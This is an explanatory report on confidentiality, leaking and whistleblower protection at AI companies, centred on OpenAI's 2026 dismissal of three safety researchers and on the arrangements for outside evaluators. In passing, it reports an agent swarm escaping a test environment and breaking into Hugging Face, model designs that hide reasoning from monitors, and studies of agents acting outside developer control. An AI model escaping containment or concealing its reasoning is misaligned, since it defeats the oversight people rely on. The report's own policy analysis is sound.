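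Wasil and colleagues propose that AI companies set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams. Researchers would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a paper or sharing a model. They could store withheld findings in a private repository that records the date, which could later help them prove they were first. The physicists of 1939 hoped to use journals' dates of receipt in the same way.

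An internal board would see the dangerous details without spreading them outside the company, and its members would understand the work. But they would be judging their own employer's products. Navaie's committees would reduce this problem by including outsiders.

Navaie has also tested the scoring system for his standards on eight alignment papers. Agreement between raters was 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests different people can apply the standards consistently, but the trial didn't test whether a committee would make good decisions about what to withhold.

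## Safety staff, outside evaluators and whistleblowers

Rules that keep dangerous knowledge inside a company can also stop warnings from getting out. An employee who thinks a new model is unsafe has usually learned why from confidential tests, so she can hardly explain the danger without describing something the company has told her to protect. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty when they write up their reviews. A company that enforces its rules loosely may let weapons-related findings or algorithmic insights leak, but if it enforces them strictly, the public may hear about a danger only after it has done harm.

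### Sharing, leaking and whistleblowing

Authorised sharing means passing on information with permission from someone entitled to give it, and leaking means passing it on without that permission, whatever the motive. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, such as a director, a regulator or a journalist.

Whether a whistleblower has leaked information depends largely on whom she tells. An employee who uses her company's hotline has its permission, and one who writes to a regulator may have a legal right to do so even if her employer objects. If either sends the same information to a newspaper, she has probably leaked it. A sincere belief that she is making the world safer doesn't settle the question, because Theodore Hall believed the same when he gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

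It can be hard to say whether a researcher has leaked when she tells an outside evaluator more than the contract covers. Suppose the contract covers the logs of an incident, and the evaluator asks why the model kept taking a strange shortcut. An honest answer would reveal a training technique that the contract doesn't mention. If the company told her to provide whatever the evaluator needed, she may answer. If it told her to hand over only certain files, her answer is a leak, though probably a minor one because the evaluator has also promised confidentiality. Many instructions are vaguer than these, and the company can then fairly ask whether she could have checked first and whether she hid what she did.

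Redaction doesn't always prevent leaks either. Even with every technical detail removed, a researcher's proposal that all companies avoid a certain model design could reveal that her employer was considering it.

The legal status of a disclosure also does not always match its danger. An employee who tells a journalist that her company skipped a safety test gives attackers almost no useful information, but she may well have broken her contract. An employee who sends a regulator the full transcript of a weapons test may be within her rights, yet she has made another copy of hazardous material. She could instead tell the regulator that the transcript exists and let its staff demand it from the company.

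### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who had all worked on keeping AI models open to inspection. Reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps in a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Wang, that urged companies to preserve people's ability to read these steps. By the summer of 2026, staff at AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down.

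The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

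In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, examine the incident, and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the logs. Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak worried that METR would see too little, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

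On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source. Its security staff questioned several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

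The researchers say they heard different reasons. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He thought OpenAI was hinting that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

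Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for work, and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated with directors and senior executives when dealing with outsiders. They denied being the source for The Information's story, and Greenblatt has also denied giving reporters confidential information. Balesni and Korbak have said they believe their safety work was the real reason for the dismissals.

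OpenAI rejects that explanation. Its research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) printed in full. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also praised the three researchers' willingness to challenge ideas and said the company had supported their work and trusted them enormously.

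The research leaders agreed with the letter that OpenAI should help keep advanced models open to monitoring, and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the inbox was not in itself the problem. The company gave few other details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

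Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has not identified the information, the people who received it or the rules it says the researchers broke. The researchers have not produced Balesni's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt, and the deleted messages may no longer exist. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, since describing a secret can spread it and an accusation can lead to a lawsuit. But without the evidence, outsiders can't tell a justified dismissal from retaliation.

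Korbak calls setting messages to delete automatically a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and it limits what a thief can read on a stolen phone. But it also prevents an employer from checking what its staff told an outsider, and honest staff cannot prove that they gave nothing away.

OpenAI was investigating a suspected leak, so it had a reason to question these people that had nothing to do with their opinions. But safety staff will often be early suspects in a leak inquiry because their jobs involve talking to outsiders. Suppose 200 people know a secret, and 20 of them deal regularly with outside researchers. If each of the 20 is five times as likely as any other colleague to be the source, the chance that the source is among them is 100/280, or about 36 percent. It makes sense to question them first, but the source is probably someone else. If investigators search only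 those 20 people's phones, they may find minor violations, such as an unapproved app, that are just as common among the other 180.

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's decision was right, because staff can't avoid a mistake that nobody has described to them. The blogger thezvi argued in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's requests whether or not it meant to follow them, so the endorsement reveals little about its intentions.

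On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Their letter cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the July incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the two employees raised their concerns internally and leaked nothing, but did not get the monitoring they wanted.

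### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner had sent some board members a memo about the danger of Chinese espionage.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said OpenAI had formally warned him for taking the memo to the board. By his account, the alleged leak was a document of ideas about safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said that when he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him, rather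 than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni both say they removed the secrets from a document before showing it to outsiders. Authors are poor judges of whether they have removed every secret, and a publication review could have caught anything they missed or confirmed in writing that they had missed nothing. The cases differ in how much OpenAI explained. Aschenbrenner says it told him exactly what he had done, so outsiders could judge whether the line about AGI deserved protection. thezvi thinks the explanation made OpenAI look worse, and suggests the experience may have influenced how it handled the 2026 dismissals.

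Another dispute in 2024 concerned a lifelong non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Such an agreement forbids people to criticise a company, even if they use only public information, so it adds nothing to the protection that a confidentiality agreement gives to dangerous knowledge.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. That May, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted him among eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It gave up the agreements because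 of bad publicity, without a court or regulator forcing it to.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism and to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, but wanted protection for employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when those channels had failed and how much to reveal.

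### What the law protects

Many American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, these laws did not help the signatories of the open letter, because the dangers they feared came from conduct that was not yet illegal. For example, a company breaks no rule by building a model that nobody can monitor.

California's SB 53 partly closes this gap. Since January 2026 it has protected employees of companies that train the largest models, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act, which also requires companies to publish safety documents. The company may not punish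 them for such a report or use a contract to prevent one.

SB 53 protects employees only if they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. METR and Redwood are not on that list, so this part of SB 53 might not protect Korbak even if OpenAI dismissed him purely for warning METR about a danger. He would have a better claim if he could show that OpenAI punished him for reporting a sufficiently specific danger to his own managers.

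Retaliation is difficult to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in such a position can prove retaliation. SB 53 makes this easier by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons.

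Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report breaches of federal law or security weaknesses that might let a foreign entity steal AI technology. It would also cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, even if the danger was lawful.

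In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but it was still pending in early November. Like the Senate bill on vetting at Pentagon AI suppliers, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Lau and colleagues report that many incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate technology companies. This may help the bill, which already has Democratic support, but the new Democratic majority has not yet agreed on how to handle AI.

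The European Union's general whistleblower directive, adopted in 2019, has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can also report directly to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But someone dismissed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use the directive against an American employer.

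| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who handle serious safety risks | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, former workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial catastrophic dangers, or breaches of SB 53 | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and failures to respond to specific dangers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
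| To whom | Managers, colleagues able to act, the attorney general or a federal authority | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Internal channels, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending | In force, and applied to the AI Act since August 2026 |

In the United States, a confidentiality agreement can forbid an employee to send training methods to an outside researcher, give internal documents to a newspaper, or keep copies when she leaves. Federal trade-secret law protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. A researcher who reports a model design that she considers dangerous but that breaks no law may not be protected.

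### Evaluators inside the company

A company can reduce the need for anyone to take evidence out by letting outside evaluators examine it internally. An embedded evaluator works on the company's premises or systems, sees confidential material and publishes conclusions without the most sensitive details. In early 2026 METR tried a limited version of this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier reviews, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR was able to publish its conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations outside their developers' control, though not robust ones.

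In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that it did this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

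Evaluators with less access also have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. The restriction is partly understandable, since biological findings may be among the most dangerous. But it gives Anthropic the most control over an evaluator in the field where outsiders already find its claims hardest to check.

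Anthropic also withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture, or internal design, of its models. It has reason to be careful with architecture because METR also works with its competitors, and METR's staff can't forget one company's design when they work with another. But architecture also affects how much of a model's reasoning people can read, which was the safety question the dismissed OpenAI researchers were working on. Without the architecture, METR can still test how well monitoring works on a finished model, but it will find it harder to foresee problems with the next one. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that disputes arise because information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to risk.

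At the 1 percent yearly risk assumed earlier, there is about a 6 percent chance that at least one of the six METR staff would leak a given secret within a year. A company could justify that risk if the evaluators have a good chance of finding a serious danger that its own staff missed or felt unable to report.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reported that the dismissed researchers feared their case "may be used to justify ending" work with outside auditors. OpenAI continued that work, and on 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can get unreleased versions of models, source code, training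 data and discussions with its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs.

OpenAI's agreements with its outside evaluators are narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluators have no access to Slack and can talk only to certain staff. Nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, a smaller task than the broad survey it had proposed. METR had also asked, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, to analyse developers' internal incidents. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

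A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. Under the terms, Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but it can't redact material merely because a finding is unfavourable.

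This protects OpenAI from a careless or mistaken remark and prevents the company from hiding that a gap exists. It may still discourage an employee from talking, because OpenAI can infer from a request for confirmation that somebody raised the subject. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help if a developer couldn't work out who had said what.

All three dismissed researchers criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. They are hardly neutral, but the published terms support them on the extent of access. OpenAI can reply that these are pilots and that longer arrangements will follow. The redaction rules have been used too little to show how they will work, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings from an earlier pilot, according to Hindustan Times.

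Other industries have used secure rooms for longer. In such a room, an auditor reads sensitive files on a computer that the files' owner controls, without a phone or an internet connection, and takes out only approved notes. From 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearances examined the company's source code. A board led by a British intelligence official oversaw the work and published yearly reports. In 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering.

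The centre showed that outsiders can examine a company's secrets and still publish damaging conclusions. It also had trouble confirming that the code it examined was the code running in Britain's telephone networks, and Huawei was slow to fix the problems it found. An AI evaluator working in a secure room would likewise need proof that the model they are testing is the one the company uses.

### Written rules and confidential channels

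The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes such a rule, under which employees should share information unless it falls into a listed category, such as model architecture. An employee who receives an unexpected question may therefore answer by default. If the rule allowed only what the contract lists, she would have to refuse or risk her job.

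A written rule also needs to name an approved messaging app that keeps records, and a person who can quickly decide doubtful cases. It could also protect staff from dismissal for mistakes they report promptly. Such a rule would have settled several of the questions in the OpenAI dispute, including whether Korbak could use Signal. It would not help much with a secret that the employee doesn't recognise as one. Anthropic's rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

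SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to run an internal channel for reporting dangers anonymously. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell its directors and officers about reports and responses at least every quarter. This creates a record that directors were warned. But few people may know about a particular danger, so the details of an anonymous report can reveal who wrote it. Starting in 2027, the attorney general will publish yearly anonymised summaries of the reports the state receives, so there is no public evidence yet of how often people use the act's protections.

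Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA instead of to the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons, and the regulator generally doesn't penalize accidental violations reported within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. A similar scheme could collect near misses from AI laboratories. It would be less useful for accusations against management, because these could threaten a laboratory's most important product, while a pilot's report doesn't usually threaten an airline's.

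Intelligence staff can take an urgent concern involving secrets to an inspector general, an internal watchdog who already has clearance to read the evidence. The law provides for the complaint to then go to the intelligence committees in Congress. In August 2019 an official used this route to complain about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Although the official had followed the rules and kept classified material away from the press, the complaint reached Congress only because the inspector general told the committees it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

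Regulators also need to know what to ask for. When California sued OpenAI in November over the July incident, the state complained that the company had answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the claims. An employee who knew which records existed could legally tell the attorney general's staff what to request, without having to copy any files, if she reasonably believed the records showed a danger that SB 53 covers.
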